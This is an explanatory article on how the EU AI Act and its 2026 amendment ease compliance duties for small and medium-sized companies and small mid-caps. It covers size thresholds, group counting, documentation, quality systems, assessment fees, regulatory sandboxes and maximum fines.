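# Relief for small and medium-sized companies under the EU AI Act

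## Which companies qualify, and what the law asks of them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans certain practices and sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) get easier terms on some duties: simpler documents, lower assessment fees, priority in supervised test programmes and lower maximum fines. In July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended part of this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps (SMCs).

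### The duties of a provider

Most of the relief goes to providers, which are companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that only uses a system bought from another company is a deployer and has fewer duties. However, a deployer that uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider.

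An AI system can count as high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, recruitment and the administration of justice. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system counts as high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment.

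The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, check its training and test data for quality and bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. It must record this in the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for keeping its high-risk products compliant. Before anyone sells or uses the system, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. After launch, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents to the authorities.

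The cost of compliance depends a lot on who carries out the conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. Only biometric systems on that list can currently involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to do such assessments. A system under Annex I goes through the assessment procedure in its product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards, the official European technical norms. A manufacturer that builds in high-risk AI keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. However, the AI standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

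Much of this cost is fixed. The length of a technical file has little to do with the size of the company that wrote it. A ten-person firm and a multinational selling the same CV-screening tool need the same bias tests and the same account of the training data. If, for illustration, the first round of compliance costs €300,000, that is 6% of a year's turnover for a company with sales of €5 million, and 0.06% for one with sales of €500 million. Some costs, especially monitoring, grow with sales, and a large company usually has more systems to document, but it can spread one quality system and one legal department across all of them. The European Commission asserts in the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 amendment, that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on SMEs and SMCs. It gives no figures by company size there, so the claim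 rests on the reasoning about fixed costs.

### The size limits

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The category includes micro and small enterprises. A small mid-cap (SMC) is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff, and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. The SMC limits are three times the SME limits. They come from *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises*, the annex to a European Commission recommendation of May 2025, while the SME limits come from a 2003 recommendation.

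A company must always meet the staff limit, but it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. An AI start-up with 200 staff and €10 million in turnover is still an SME even if investors have just put €600 million into its bank account, because its turnover is under the limit. A software reseller with 200 staff, €300 million in turnover and few assets also qualifies, because its balance sheet is under the limit. A company that meets the staff limit for a category falls outside it only if both its turnover and its balance sheet are over the limits. A firm with 100 staff, €80 million in turnover and a €60 million balance sheet is therefore an SMC rather than an SME.

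The Commission's annex also sets out how to measure a company's size. It counts staff in full-time, full-year equivalents, so part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions. Owner-managers count, but apprentices do not. Turnover excludes value added tax. The figures come from the latest approved accounts, or from a good-faith estimate if the company is too new to have any. A company loses its status only if it exceeds the ceilings in two consecutive accounting periods.

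### Counting the rest of the group

An autonomous company uses only its own figures to determine whether it qualifies. Any other company must add the figures of its partner and linked enterprises, under rules that are broadly the same in the SME and SMC recommendations.

Two enterprises are linked when one controls the other, typically through a majority of the voting rights, but also through a right to appoint most of the board or a contract that gives it dominant influence. Enterprises can also be linked through a third, so two subsidiaries of one parent are linked to each other. The company adds 100% of the staff, turnover and balance sheet of every linked enterprise to its own figures. Two enterprises are partners when one holds a stake of 25% or more in the other but does not control it. The company adds a partner's figures in proportion to the stake, so a 30% holding adds 30% of them.

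Consider a 40-person AI company with a turnover of €6 million. On its own figures it is an SME by a wide margin. Now suppose that it is a wholly owned subsidiary in a group of 10,000 people. The parent and every other subsidiary are linked to it, all of their staff count in full, and its headcount for legal purposes is 10,000. It is neither an SME nor an SMC, and its turnover no longer matters because the staff limit has already decided the question. Smaller stakes give different results:

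| Owner of a stake in the 40-person company | Staff added | Total | Category, if the finances also fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-person company with 20% | 0 | 40 | SME |
| 1,000-person company with 30% | 300 | 340 | SMC |
| 10,000-person group with 30% | 3,000 | 3,040 | Neither |
| 10,000-person group with 100% | 9,960 | 10,000 | Neither |

Several exceptions favour young technology companies. Venture capital funds, universities and institutional investors may hold 25% or more of a company without becoming partners, as long as they do not control it. Under the SMC annex, even an investment fund with a majority stake is not linked to the company, and neither are the other companies in its portfolio, if all of them keep separate accounts and the fund has set a strategy in advance for selling its stake. However, a company in which public bodies control 25% or more generally cannot be an SMC.

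### Do the counting rules apply under the AI Act?

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the rules on partner and linked enterprises apply. The amended Act defines an SME by reference to Article 2 of the 2003 annex, and an SMC by reference to point (2) of the 2025 annex. Those two provisions contain the size ceilings, but the rules on partner and linked enterprises are in later articles and points, which the definitions do not cite. On a strictly literal reading, the 40-person subsidiary could count only its own staff, declare itself an SME and claim the relief.

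Article 63(1), as amended, does not settle whether a subsidiary's SME status depends on the size of its group. It lets SMEs comply with parts of the quality management system in a simplified manner, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A lawyer for the subsidiary would argue that legislators wrote a group test here because the SME definition does not already contain one. But the Article 63(1) condition also excludes companies that would be SMEs even with their group counted, such as a 20-person company with a 5-person sister firm, so it has an effect whether or not the definition counts the group.

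The case for counting the group seems stronger. In the recitals, the preamble that courts use to interpret an EU law, the European Union states that the definitions should correspond to those in the two annexes, without singling out a provision. The ceilings are also hard to apply without the later points in the annexes. Point (2) refers to companies that "employ fewer than 750 persons", but the rules on which year's staff to count and how to treat part-timers are in those later points. If those rules apply, it is difficult to see why the ones on group ties should not.

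The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2025), a September 2025 note on a different set of laws, supports the same conclusion. In it, officials discussed raising the SMC ceilings in a package that brings the category into data protection and other fields. They warned that switching to new numbers would require "consequential technical changes to incorporate the crucial calculation elements" from the Commission's annex. The Commission's draft had cited only point 2 for the data protection law, so the officials apparently assumed that this citation brought the calculation rules with it. The note is preparatory and binds no one, and only the Court of Justice can give a final reading of the AI Act's definitions. A subsidiary that plans its compliance around the literal reading risks finding out late that it owed the full set of duties all along.

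### Why the EU created a mid-cap category

The Commission proposed the new category because companies face a jump in obligations as they grow. Under the original AI Act, a company that outgrew SME status moved straight into the same class as a multinational. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* describes SMCs as faster-growing and more innovative than SMEs, but with similar difficulties over administrative burden, and aims for a smooth transition between the two classes. *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*, a European Parliament press release on the parallel package for other laws, calls the problem the "cliff-edge", the usual term in Brussels.

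The Commission put the number of small mid-caps (SMCs) at about 38,000, compared with roughly 26 million SMEs, according to the EESC's *Omnibus on small mid-caps*, a background page from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society. The Council of the EU cites a figure showing that around a fifth of SMCs had been SMEs three years earlier. Losing relief by outgrowing SME status therefore affects some thousands of companies, only a fraction of which will make high-risk AI. Extending the relief to SMCs still leaves a cutoff at 750 staff.

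### How the amendment became law, and when the duties start

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, followed on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Legislators treated the matter as urgent because the AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026.

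The duties for Annex III systems would have started on that date, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The amendment postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and other support, but the adopted law sets fixed dates. The duties were delayed because standards were late and national preparations were slow, and the delay applies to companies of every size.

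Providers of any size also get a concession for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

### A second, wider definition of the mid-cap

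While the AI amendment was in its last stages, the EU agreed on a broader definition of SMCs for other purposes. In Omnibus IV, the package that the Council officials were discussing in 2025, the Commission proposed limits of 750 staff and €150 million in turnover. Some governments wanted to raise these to 1,000 staff and €450 million, while others feared that so wide a class would dilute support for SMEs. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* describes the provisional deal of 9 June 2026, which covers companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million.

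Parliament adopted the SMC regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, the Italian newswire Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Imprese*. As of 27 November, the Council had not yet formally adopted it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The regulation will enter into force twenty days after publication.

Omnibus IV does not change which companies qualify under the AI Act. *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), a Czech news report from První zprávy, lists the laws the package amends, which cover data protection, capital markets, trade defence, batteries, fluorinated gases and critical infrastructure. The AI Act is not among them, and its definition still refers to the Commission's recommendation with the 750-staff limit. Once Omnibus IV is in force, a company with 900 staff and €180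 million in turnover will be a small mid-cap under the data protection rules and a large enterprise under the AI Act.

The two definitions could still converge. In its report on Omnibus IV, the European Parliament asked for a review every five years, with the goal of a single harmonised definition across EU law. The Commission might also change the ceilings in the AI Act more directly, by amending point (2) of its own recommendation, because the Act incorporates them by reference. The wording of the definition leaves unclear whether a later change to the recommendation would apply to the Act automatically.

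## Simpler documents, scaled quality systems and lower assessment fees

The AI Act makes it easier for smaller providers of high-risk systems to write the technical file, run a quality management system and pay for an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment gave SMCs the simplified file, but not the main concession on quality management or the reduced fees.

| Concession | 2024 Act | Proposal | Adopted law |
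|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11) | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs | SMEs and SMCs |
| Quality system in proportion to size (Article 17) | All providers | All, with SMEs and SMCs named | All, with SMEs and SMCs named |
| Simplified elements of the quality system (Article 63) | Microenterprises without partner or linked enterprises | All SMEs | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises |
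| Reduced assessment fees (Article 62) | SMEs | No change | No change |

### What the technical file contains

Annex IV lists nine items. The file opens with a general description of the system, covering its purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for use. The longest item covers how the provider built the system. It includes the design choices and the reasons for them, the architecture, the computing resources, where the training data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, the arrangements for human oversight, the cybersecurity measures, and signed and dated test reports.

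The provider must then set out the system's limits, including its accuracy for the groups of people on whom customers will use it, and justify the metrics it chose. The remaining items are the risk-management system, changes over the product's life, the standards applied, the EU declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after launch. The provider must keep the file up to date and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

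The original Act's 2024 wording, which DATUREX's *Technical documentation* reproduces, already let every SME supply these items in a simplified manner, but it required the Commission to design the form for "small and microenterprises". A 200-person company could therefore have used a form meant for much smaller ones. The proposal and the adopted law both extend the right to SMCs and require a form that suits all of these companies. The Commission's job is now harder because the same form has to work for a two-person start-up and a manufacturer with 700 staff.

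A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form rather than write its own short version, so it cannot use the concession until the form exists. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published it, and Article 11 sets no deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the full text of the Digital Omnibus proposal, lists a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation but does not include the form. The Commission has released a different draft template for comment, but the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes it as a questionnaire for certain deployers, so it does not help a provider with its technical file.

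The Commission does have a deadline for one part of the technical documentation, the monitoring plan. It must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems start. During the negotiations, Denmark had asked for guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months ahead, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Under the final recitals, supporting measures need only be in place "in due time". A small provider that waits for the official documents before it starts writing could have very little time left.

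### What a simplified form can and cannot shorten

Article 11 still requires the file to contain, at a minimum, the elements in Annex IV. SMEs and SMCs may provide those elements "in a simplified manner", which suggests the Commission's form can shorten each answer but cannot drop any of the nine items. The article does not specify which answers the Commission will shorten, but the descriptive parts are the most likely. For example, a form could replace a long narrative about the training data with fixed questions on its source, size, period and known gaps.

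Companies that use the simplified form still have to do the work it documents. The Act's requirements on data, accuracy and risk management do not vary with company size, so the provider of a CV-screening tool still has to test whether the tool wrongly rejects women or older applicants more often than others. If the test takes three weeks and the write-up takes three days, the form can save part of the three days.

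Notified bodies must accept the form in a conformity assessment, so they cannot insist that a small company submit the full-length file. Annex VII, which governs these assessments, still lets a notified body demand further evidence, require more tests or run its own, and in some circumstances examine the training data and the model. The same powers apply when a notified body checks the AI in an Annex I product.

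Most providers of Annex III systems assess the systems themselves, so no outsider has to read the form before the product goes on sale. The first outside reader may be a national authority investigating a complaint. The completed form is then the provider's main evidence that it complied, and a company that gave very short answers will need to have its underlying test records ready.

The benefit is also smaller for companies whose products fall under the laws listed in Annex I. A maker of medical devices must produce a single file that covers both the AI Act and the device law. Article 11 simplifies only the Annex IV elements of that file, and the device law's documentation requirements still apply in full. Such companies may gain more from a power the amendment gives the Commission, which covers providers of every size. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already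 gives equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced.

### Quality management in proportion to size

Article 17 lists thirteen matters that the quality management system must cover, including a compliance strategy, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

A provider has to cover all thirteen matters but may do so in proportion to the size of its organisation. In a ten-person company, the technical director might approve each design change and log the decision in the software the team already uses. A company of 600 would probably need a formal approval procedure, with different people proposing and approving the change.

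The original Act already gave this flexibility to every provider, including multinationals. The proposal and the adopted law only add that proportionality matters particularly for SMEs and SMCs. An SMC could cite the new wording in a dispute with an authority, but the wording gives it little that it could not already claim. Every provider must still respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires.

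Article 63 is a stronger concession. It lets some companies comply with certain elements of the quality system in a simplified way, and the Commission must specify those elements in guidelines. Under Article 17, a company must judge for itself how much procedure is enough for its size, and an authority may later disagree. A company using Article 63 could cite the guidelines instead. They would not bind a court, but an authority would find it awkward to penalise a company for following them.

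The 2024 Act allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, to use a simplified quality system. The amendment extends this right to independent SMEs with up to 249 staff. It excludes SMCs, so a company that grows from an SME into an SMC keeps the simplified technical file but has to meet the ordinary standard for its quality system.

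The Commission's proposal was inconsistent about SMCs. Its draft of Article 63 covered only SMEs, but its explanatory memorandum listed, among the documents in preparation, guidelines on what "SMEs and SMCs" may simplify. The adopted article mentions only SMEs, so an SMC should not count on such guidelines even if the Commission writes them with SMCs in mind. Article 63 sets no deadline for the guidelines, and the law does not name any element that a company may simplify.

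In its guidelines, the Commission must preserve the level of protection and the need to comply with the high-risk requirements. Under the second paragraph of Article 63, which the amendment did not change, the concession does not exempt firms from other duties, such as risk management, data governance, human oversight and incident reporting. The guidelines might let a small firm merge several written procedures into one, but they could not excuse it from reporting a serious incident.

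The right to a simplified quality system may matter less than it seems for makers of regulated products. Medical-device companies already run a quality system under the device law, and Article 17 lets a provider of any size add the AI elements to that system. The amended Article 43 also makes the quality system part of the assessment for Annex I products. Notified bodies must accept the simplified documentation form, but Article 63 does not oblige them to accept a simplified quality system.

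### The ownership condition

The original microenterprise rule excluded any company with a partner or linked enterprise. The Commission's proposal dropped this condition when it widened the group to all SMEs. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating table of 8 May 2026 that sets the institutions' drafts side by side, shows that Parliament's version also had no ownership condition. The Council's version restored it, and the negotiators adopted the Council's wording.

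The negotiating table gives no reason for the ownership condition, but the likely aim is to stop large groups from using small subsidiaries to qualify for the relief. Suppose a multinational develops a recruitment tool and puts it on the market through a 40-person company it owns. The parent can pay for a full compliance department. Without the condition, the subsidiary could try to claim SME status on its own headcount and run a simpler quality system, even for a product sold by the whole group's sales force. The ownership condition blocks this whether or not the SME definition counts the rest of the group.

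The condition also shuts out many companies that no large group controls. It contains no size threshold for the other enterprise, so even a tiny subsidiary is enough to disqualify its owner. For a 30-person AI company, the results would be as follows:

| Ownership of the 30-person company | Simplified quality-system elements? |
|---|---|
| The founders hold all the shares and own no other business | Yes |
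| A venture capital fund holds 30% and does not control the company | Yes |
| An industrial manufacturer holds 30% | No, the manufacturer is a partner |
| A venture capital fund holds 55% of the votes | No, the fund is linked |
| The company owns a three-person sales subsidiary abroad | No, the subsidiary is linked |

A typical early-stage start-up, in which several funds each hold a minority, keeps its access as long as the funds do not control it, separately or together. The risk of losing it rises when one fund takes a majority, or when an industrial company buys 25% or more. Article 63 refers to the 2003 recommendation on SMEs, under which a fund with most of the votes counts as a linked enterprise. The exception for investment funds with a majority stake appears only in the 2025 definition of SMCs.

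Start-ups that reorganise under an American parent company to attract investors face the same problem. The European operating company then has a linked enterprise, even if the parent has almost no staff and the same founders run both. But an independent software firm with 240 employees qualifies. To exclude only large groups, legislators could have applied the condition to the group's combined size instead.

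One recital still reflects the Commission's original plan. In it, the stated purpose is to extend the right to "all SMEs, including start-ups", with no mention of ownership. A start-up with a foreign subsidiary cannot rely on that sentence, because a recital cannot override the clear wording of an article.

### Which systems need an outside assessment

The fee concession helps only companies that pay for an assessment, and among Annex III systems only biometric ones can need a notified body. The biometric category covers remote identification, the sorting of people by sensitive traits and emotion recognition, where the law permits them. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications may either assess itself or hire a notified body. If neither exists, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use a notified body. If standards are late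 and there are no common specifications, a small biometrics company must therefore pay for an assessment it could otherwise have done itself.

Under Annex I, many smaller companies will deal with a notified body because of medical devices. The amendment takes some other products out of the high-risk rules. Equipment no longer makes its AI high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference that poses no danger to health or safety.

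Legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's product duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission will write matching requirements into the machinery law. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on technical documentation and Article 17 on quality management, but the Commission has no explicit instruction to reflect Article 62 or Article 63. A small maker of AI-controlled machines therefore has no guarantee of reduced fees or simplified quality-system elements.

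### Reduced fees

Article 62(2) requires conformity assessment fees for SME providers to be reduced in proportion to "their size, market size and other relevant indicators", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 62* page. The provision sets no percentage, scale or maximum fee. It also does not define "market size", which could mean the company's sales or the total demand for its kind of product.

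Article 62(2) also doesn't specify who must grant the reduction, but the 2024 recitals refer to notified bodies setting the fees. Many of these are commercial companies, and no one compensates them for the discount. They could recover it by charging larger customers more or by raising their list prices before applying it. Medical device law requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, which at least lets customers compare offers. Article 62(2) includes no such duty, so a small biometrics firm may find it hard to tell whether it received a real reduction.

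Neither the Commission's proposal nor the adopted law extends the reduction to SMCs. Legislators wrote in the recitals that measures for small operators should reach SMCs "where appropriate", but did not explain why fees did not qualify. An SMC can negotiate a lower fee but has no right to one. Certificates last at most five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, so a company that got its first certificate as an SME might pay the full fee at renewal because it has grown.

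If a company builds both a general-purpose model and a biometric system on top of it, the system falls under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. When the system needs an outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission under a special procedure. The Commission must hand the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly. The new provision on these payments does not mention SMEs, but the assessment still takes place under Article 43, so the general fee reduction should apply.

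### Too few assessors

Lower fees do little for a company that cannot find an assessor. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. After negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for Annex I systems by one year, Team-NB called the extra time insufficient. It argued that legislators had let almost two years pass without setting up national procedures to designate notified bodies for AI. It thought designation might begin in early 2027, leaving less than two years to approve assessors and assess devices, and it expected bottlenecks towards the deadline.

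Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, and its statement is a forecast that gives no count of assessors or applications. But they know their own workload and have been through a similar process under the medical-device rules. If they are right, small companies are likely to be hurt most. A large manufacturer can offer a notified body years of repeat business, while a start-up has one product and limited cash to cover the wait. Article 62 gives SMEs no priority in the queue, and a notified body with more work than it can handle has little commercial reason to favour customers who pay less.

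The amendment is meant to increase assessment capacity in two ways. First, an assessment body can apply once for designation under both a product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for this, and a single AI Act designation covers every product law for which the body is approved. Second, bodies that already assess products may check the AI in them before they are designated under the AI Act, if their earlier approval examined certain points such as independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

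It is not clear how long this interim permission lasts. The recitals describe it as a power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin on 2 August 2028. The article contains only the deadline for applications and no end date, so a body that applies on time could probably continue while it waits for a decision. A small device maker would still be wise to ask its notified body early whether it has applied.

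## Priority in regulatory sandboxes and lower maximum fines

A company that is unsure which rules apply to its product can use an AI regulatory sandbox. There it develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority, which explains what the law requires of that product. SMEs have priority for places and normally pay nothing. SMCs have neither advantage in the national sandboxes, but they would have priority in a separate one that the AI Office may set up. SMCs also gained lower maximum fines, except for the practices that the AI Act bans outright.

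### From application to exit report

The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. *KI-forordningen* (2026), from the Norwegian EU law website Europalov, reproduces the recitals. Under these rules, authorities judge a project by the legal or practical problem it raises, how much regulators and the sector could learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and its novelty. A new use for an existing technology counts as novel, so a start-up does not need to invent anything. But sandboxes should focus on questions where the law is uncertain, so a company that knows its CV-screening tool is high-risk and only wants help with the technical file is probably a weak candidate.

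Article 58 gives the authority three months to tell an applicant its decision. A rejected applicant can appeal under ordinary administrative law, and the authority must give its reasons.

A successful applicant then agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. The plan sets out the project's aims, the safeguards against risks and the support the authority will provide. For the CV-screening tool, it might allow three months of tests on old applications, followed by a trial at two employers whose recruiters still make every decision. Under the 2026 amendment, the plan for any such real-world trial becomes part of the sandbox plan.

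During the tests, the authority advises the company and watches for risks. If it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce, it can suspend the tests or end the company's participation. Data protection authorities must also take part when the project uses personal data.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, and the company can also ask for written proof of what it completed. It may use both documents in its conformity assessment, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them positively into account. However, leaving a sandbox is not official approval and creates no presumption that the system complies. For the many Annex III providers that assess their own systems, the exit report is mainly useful as evidence if an authority investigates later.

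### What the protection from fines covers

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for infringing the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the conditions of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply.

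Participants remain liable for any damage the experiment causes to other people. If the CV-screening trial wrongly rejects an applicant because of her age and she sues, the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that an authority approved the plan.

The protection also adds little early in development, when a company has few AI Act duties to breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A start-up that tests its tool in-house on old applications therefore faces little risk under the Act, with or without a sandbox. The protection matters more once the trial involves real applicants. Its wording covers only "prospective providers", while the sentence on damages names both providers and prospective providers. A company that already sells the system should therefore ask the authority whether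 it has the same protection.

Sandboxes in other fields can suspend some legal requirements, but the AI Act's sandbox rules contain no general power to waive the Act's requirements. A participant has to meet them in full when it starts selling a high-risk system. In September 2026, the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds in a recommendation, which Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes as non-binding. Member states agreed on the principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), which reports that temporary exemptions are possible in such sandboxes.

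### Priority and free places for SMEs

Article 62(1)(a) gives priority in national sandboxes to SMEs that have a registered office or a branch in the EU and meet the entry criteria. Other SMEs may still apply, but without priority. The article does not specify how much weight priority carries. An authority could put every qualifying SME ahead of every larger applicant, or it could use size only to choose between equally good projects, which would help SMEs much less.

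SMEs take part free of charge, but the authority may recover exceptional costs. A project that needs an expensive outside test site might incur such costs. The authority must announce them in advance and charge them fairly and proportionately. Public authorities participate on the same terms as SMEs. Everyone else, including SMCs, may have to pay a fee equal to the actual cost of the services.

The Commission never proposed to give SMCs priority or free access to the national sandboxes. Under the amended Article 57, one purpose of sandboxes is to bring AI systems to market faster, "in particular" those of SMEs and SMCs. An SMC can cite this in its application, but it does not entitle the company to a place. A company that grows from 240 to 260 staff can therefore lose its priority and free access.

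An SMC that does not get a sandbox place can still test a high-risk system in real-world conditions under Article 60. The amendment extends this option from Annex III systems to many products in Annex I. The company needs a testing plan and must meet conditions that protect the people involved, but it does not get the sandbox's protection from fines.

### Few places so far

Priority has little value if there are hardly any places. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note from April 2026, reports a count that the researcher Deirdre Ahern made in August 2025:

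| Status of the AI sandbox in August 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Running | 1 (Spain) |
| Being set up | 5 |
| Announced | 4 |
| No plans communicated | 16 |

These figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states and are more than a year old, so other sandboxes may have opened since. Spain's pilot opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act that drew on the pilot. Other companies can use these guidelines too, so even a small sandbox can help companies that don't take part in it.

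Even so, if all 27 member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's, the EU would have only 324 places. Most small providers of high-risk AI would probably not get a place.

The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, though member states may share one. The Commission's proposal kept that date, but the adopted law moved it to 2 August 2027. This leaves only four months before the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on applications, its first participants will learn in early November that they have a place and could hardly finish a project before the duties begin.

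Sandboxes may also vary in quality. Marcelin warns that some authorities may have more resources than others, and that providers may choose the least strict sandbox. The Commission's implementing rules are meant to limit this variation through common selection criteria, standard templates and mutual recognition of results. But they arrived only in November 2026, after some countries had started designing their own schemes, and they cannot supply trained staff. Marcelin cites a World Bank report on financial sandboxes that found extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

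### The narrow EU-level sandbox

The amendment allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox. The European Commission had proposed priority in it for SMEs only, and the adopted law adds SMCs. This is the only sandbox in which SMCs have a right to priority, and few of them will be able to use it.

The EU-level sandbox is only for the two types of AI system that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1). The first is a system built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

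| AI system | Could it enter the EU-level sandbox? |
|---|---|
| A 60-person firm's recruitment tool, built on another company's language model | No |
| A 300-person firm's recruitment tool, built on its own language model | Yes |
| The same firm's medical device, built on its own language model | No, Annex I products are excluded |
| A 40-person firm's chatbot, integrated into a very large platform | Probably yes |

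Most small companies that use general-purpose AI are like the first firm in the table. Training a competitive language model is expensive, so they license one or download an open one. Adapting the model does not normally help them qualify, because under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

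Article 75(1) also excludes systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems of banks and of police and border authorities. The adopted law widened the first category to include models made by another company in the same corporate group, but this will rarely help an SME or SMC, because a large developer's subsidiary probably loses its priority once the whole group is counted. Independent model developers with fewer than 750 staff are likely to benefit most.

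The sandbox's opening date is also uncertain. Under the Commission's proposal, the AI Office would set it up from 2028, but the adopted law says only that the office "may" do so and sets no date. An SMC that gets in may still have to pay, because the implementing rules cover all AI sandboxes and reserve free access for SMEs and public bodies.

### What the UK's financial sandbox achieved

There is not yet much evidence on AI sandboxes, but economists have studied an older sandbox for financial technology. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened it in 2016 and admitted companies in successive cohorts. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) uses these staggered entry dates to estimate how joining affected companies' funding. It compares the change in each company's funding after it entered with the change over the same period at companies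 that had not entered.

Companies that joined the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than the comparison group, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The economists found signs of two causes: investors knew more about a company that a regulator had examined, and the company faced lower regulatory costs.

The staggered dates make the comparison more convincing because companies that joined early and late had all passed the same kind of selection. However, a company might apply just when its product is ready and it is about to look for investors, in which case some of the extra funding would have come anyway.

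The results apply only partly to AI. A British financial company generally needs the regulator's authorisation before it can serve customers, and the sandbox gave many participants a restricted authorisation for their tests, so investors could see that a major legal obstacle was shrinking. Most AI companies need no licence, and an exit report under the AI Act is not an approval, so investors may learn less from a company's participation in an AI sandbox. However, a start-up with a high-risk product also faces legal uncertainty that deters investors, and a detailed report from an authority could reduce it.

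The study also measured how companies performed, not whether their products were safer or cheaper to bring into compliance. It supports the claim that sandboxes can help young companies raise money, but it does not show that giving SMEs priority over larger applicants improves the results.

### Lower maximum fines

Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for SMEs. The 2024 Act already contained this rule for SMEs.

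| Infringement | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| High-risk, transparency and certain other duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million | 1% |

An SME with a turnover of €10 million that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems faces a maximum fine of €300,000. Without the lower cap for SMEs, the maximum would be €15 million.

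The Commission proposed to give SMCs the same rule for every fine in Article 99. In the adopted law, the European Union did so only for the second and third levels. For an SMC with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fines are as follows:

| Infringement | 2024 Act | Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| High-risk, transparency and certain other duties | €15 million | €3 million | €3 million |
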